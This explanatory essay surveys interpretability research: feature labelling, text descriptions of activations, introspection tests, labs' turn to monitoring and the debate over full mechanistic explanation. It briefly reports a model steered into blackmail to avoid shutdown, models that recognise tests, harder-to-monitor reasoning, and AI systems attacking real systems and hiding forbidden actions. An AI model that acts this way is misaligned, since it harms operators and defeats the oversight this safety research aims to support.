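At each stage, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single activation is usually hard to interpret because it helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train another program to rewrite the list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Features often have a recognisable subject, such as the colour green. To label a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly and see which words it makes the model more likely to write.

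A feature's label may not show what the feature does. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of early results, researchers asked a model the colour of grass. Two active features both seemed to be about green. When the researchers suppressed one, the model answered "Red", but suppressing the other did not change its answer.

To find out why, they traced which later features each one influenced. The feature that mattered was connected to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model write "green". The other was connected to features for the codes that web designers use for colours. The researchers predicted from this that suppressing the second feature would affect the colour codes the model gave. When they suppressed it and asked for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

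They also tested how well such predictions work in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the right one. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. With the usual descriptions, Claude scored 0.446, barely better than guessing. Adding information about each feature's connections improved the score to 0.355.

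The researchers chose features that were hard to tell apart, so these scores understate how useful labels are in easier cases. They also used only ten groups. But an investigator who wants to know why a model behaved badly may well face several similar candidates. In another experiment, the researchers found several features related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refused. Strengthening one of the features made it commit blackmail, but strengthening the others did not.

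### Turning activations into text

Reading features one by one is slow, so researchers have also trained models to describe activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the second learns to rebuild the list from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list closely matches the original, which encourages the first copy to put useful information into the description.

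Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some cases, the descriptions showed that the model's activations indicated it was being tested, although it had not written this. This matters because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them. In a separate experiment, researchers gave a model a flaw and asked AI agents to find it. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than agents using other methods.

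However, the training rewards a close match and does not directly reward truth. A description could include a plausible guess that does not worsen the match, or omit a small detail that determines the model's answer. People may also trust these descriptions too readily, as Kaufman and Murali's programmers did with inaccurate comments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main cases with independent methods, which is sensible but makes the descriptions less convenient to use.

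A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, produces a list of words instead of a description. It estimates how small changes in the activations at an intermediate stage would affect what the model goes on to write, and averages this over many passages. Some passages give such noisy estimates that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into groups, learns to exclude most of the groups that give poor readings, and filters out false readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

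Asking the model what it is doing would be easier still. Researchers have tested whether models can report their own internal states by inserting the pattern for a concept into a model's activations and asking it whether it notices anything. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated these experiments on a wide range of models and found the results "fairly messy". Much of the apparent self-knowledge could have other explanations. Outsiders cannot run the experiment on the most capable private models, which may do better, but for now a model's account of itself is weak evidence of what happened inside it.

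### From complete explanation to monitoring

In January 2025, more than 20 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations published a list of the field's unsolved problems, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Two of the researchers, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, have since described how their teams moved away from trying to explain models completely.

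Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical safety problems. Nanda explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the team would judge its methods by how well they performed on measurable tasks with current models. A researcher can spend months on an elegant account of a mechanism without learning whether it is correct, and testing it on a task with a known answer makes errors easier to notice.

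Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December. Anthropic's team had aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these worked together, but a complete explanation has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has been easier, and Anthropic now uses tools that do this in monitors for models that customers use. But Lindsey's team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. This assessment is credible because it comes from people who had worked on the more ambitious goal and had reason to want it to succeed.

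Such tools are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to how they reach their answers. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that people do not yet understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

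Even an accurate monitor can overwhelm its users with false alarms. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions will include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor will catch 99 of them. It will also flag 9,999 harmless actions, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. Operators would then be in much the same position as Intrado's night staff.

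### Amodei against Hendrycks and Hiscott

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for more urgent work on interpretability before either team announced its change of direction. In *The urgency of interpretability*, Amodei (2025) wrote that people will struggle to predict or prevent harmful behaviour in systems they don't understand. He thought researchers could plausibly build something like an MRI scanner for AI, because they had managed to find features and trace the circuits that connect them. But he warned that AI was improving faster than interpretability. Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models* reports that he wanted Anthropic to be able to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027.

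Amodei also considered this lack of understanding almost unprecedented in the history of technology. That is debatable, since early engineers didn't understand why their boilers exploded, and doctors used anaesthetics long before anyone knew how they worked. AI models do seem unusual in that their makers can measure every part of them and still not understand them.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that researchers trying to explain an AI model should start from patterns across the whole model that go with particular kinds of behaviour, instead of building up from its smallest parts. They doubted that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an account of its mechanisms short enough for a person to grasp. Complex systems such as brains and the weather don't reduce to a few simple mechanisms either, and scientists often study them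 at a higher level. A meteorologist can forecast a storm from pressure and temperature without following each molecule of air.

Shallow Review's guide *Reverse engineering* lists their essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, among several critiques. The guide estimates that the field has the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers. Neuroscientists have had similar difficulties. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) notes that many complex behaviours have proved hard to explain mechanistically, and suggests that scientists may need a new idea of what understanding means.

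The comparison with brains is useful but too pessimistic. AI researchers can record every neuron in a model, make a thousand identical copies of it and change one connection in each, which neuroscientists can't do with a person's brain. A single behaviour can also have a short explanation even when the whole system is complex. The experiment with green features showed why a model gave a particular answer, though it left nearly everything else about the model unexplained.

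Amodei's comparison with an MRI scan supports his point, because a doctor can use one to find a tumour without understanding how the patient thinks. But doctors know what tumours look like on a scan because surgeons have removed many of them and confirmed the diagnosis. Interpretability researchers have far fewer confirmed cases of hidden problems in AI models, and they created some of those themselves.

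The two sides have moved closer since 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both changed their priorities in ways that largely support Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts that models can be fully explained. The success of text descriptions supports Amodei's belief that looking inside a model can reveal problems that its answers don't. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether partial methods can become reliable enough to depend on, and whether they will keep working as models grow.

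An experiment using past incidents would help narrow the question. A company would keep copies of models that later behaved badly in real use and mix them with models that had not. Without knowing which were which, several teams would predict how each model would behave in situations they had not seen. One group of teams could only question the models and read their answers. A second group could also use text descriptions, and a third could use both methods and trace features. All teams would have the same time and computing power.

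Amodei's goal would look achievable if teams that looked inside the models predicted the failures much better and kept that advantage with larger models. Hendrycks and Hiscott would have the better case if the advantage shrank as models grew, or disappeared when the problems were real rather than planted. Comparing text descriptions with tracing would show whether researchers need to explain mechanisms to find problems.

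### Limits around the model

Some safety engineers think that even an excellent understanding of a model's internals would not be enough to ensure safety. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies Leveson's work to AI and argues that nobody can make an AI system safe through the design of the model alone, because safety depends on everything around it, including other software, the people who use it and the rules they follow. Engineers should therefore assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and arrange the rest of the system so that its mistakes do little harm. Leveson's STPA method takes a similar approach by looking for commands that would be dangerous in particular conditions.

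Dobbe gives the example of a Tesla that crashed in Florida in May 2016 while using Autopilot, killing the driver. The car did not brake for a lorry crossing the road ahead. US investigators found that the system wasn't designed to recognise a crossing lorry and that it let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to roads where vehicles don't cross, or made it harder for drivers to look away. Neither measure would have required anyone to explain how the car's software interpreted images.

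The same approach works for a spam filter. Engineers can write ordinary code that moves suspicious messages to a folder instead of deleting them, always delivers email from a user's contacts, and alerts an operator if the share of blocked messages suddenly doubles. People can read and test this code, even if the filter itself is a neural network.

Limits also have to protect the people a system makes decisions about. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities used a system that classified people by risk, and more than 26,000 families were wrongly accused of fraud. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the designers should have considered what a wrong classification would do to a family, which would have shown them the need for a proper way to challenge it. A rule that an independent person had to check each case before anyone could demand money would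 have helped these families more than an accurate explanation of the model.

But this approach still requires people to understand the model. Dobbe lists four things that anyone controlling a system must have: a goal with safety limits, the power to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. So a person supervising an AI needs a good idea of how the AI behaves. That is less than an explanation of its weights, but it is still a form of understanding that a supervisor can lack.

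Limits are also harder to set for some models than for others. A spam filter can only deliver a message or hold it back, so engineers can consider the effects of either mistake. A coding agent can write and run new programs, so it could cause harm in more ways than anyone could list. Lindsey reports that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Engineers may have to set broad limits on such agents, such as cutting off internet access, and operators need to be able to tell when an agent is trying to get around those limits.
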